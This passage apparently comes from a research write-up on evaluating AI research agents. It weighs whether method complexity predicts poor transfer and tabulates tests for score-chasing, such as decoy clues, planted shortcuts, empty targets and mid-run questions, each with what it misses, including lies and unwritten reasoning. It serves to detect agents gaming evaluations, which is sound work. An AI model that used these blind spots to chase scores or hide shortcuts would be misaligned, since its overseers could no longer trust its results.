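Complexity would be a useful warning sign only if complex methods transferred less well, and neither study tested whether they do. There are good reasons to doubt it, since simple tricks can fail badly on other problems and extra parts can make a method more reliable. For example, 63% of Chen and colleagues' methods included a component meant to preserve the model's general abilities. A developer worried about a complicated method would learn more by removing its parts one at a time and testing each version on new problems.

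### What the tests can detect

The cheaper tests in this table can help a tester decide where to use the more expensive ones.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing old and new testbeds | Gains that don't carry over | Tricks that also work on the new testbeds | About 180 independent testbeds per set for a margin of 10 points |
| Empty targets | A habit of always reporting a fault | Real faults that the agent overlooks | Training harmless models and checking false alarms |
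| Decoy clues | Trusting a clue without testing it | Tricks that rely on other clues | Planting a false clue and confirming that it is false |
| Cue removal | Dependence on a suspected clue | Clues that nobody suspects | Building a second, equally strong version of each target |
| Planted shortcuts | Willingness to use a method that fails elsewhere | Other kinds of shortcut | Low for synthetic data, higher for trained targets |
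| Mid-run questions | Score-chasing that the agent admits | Lies and unrecognised mistakes | A few model calls, then reading the logs |
| Labelling reasoning steps | Ignored evidence and untested claims | Reasoning that the agent doesn't write down | Labelling every transcript and checking a sample by hand |
| TasteVal | Inefficient choice of experiments | Choice of problem, and tricks that suit its eight tasks | About $12,000 to test Opus 5.5, plus an average of $9,123 per expert attempt |
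| Method complexity | Very little on its own | Simple tricks | Almost nothing |
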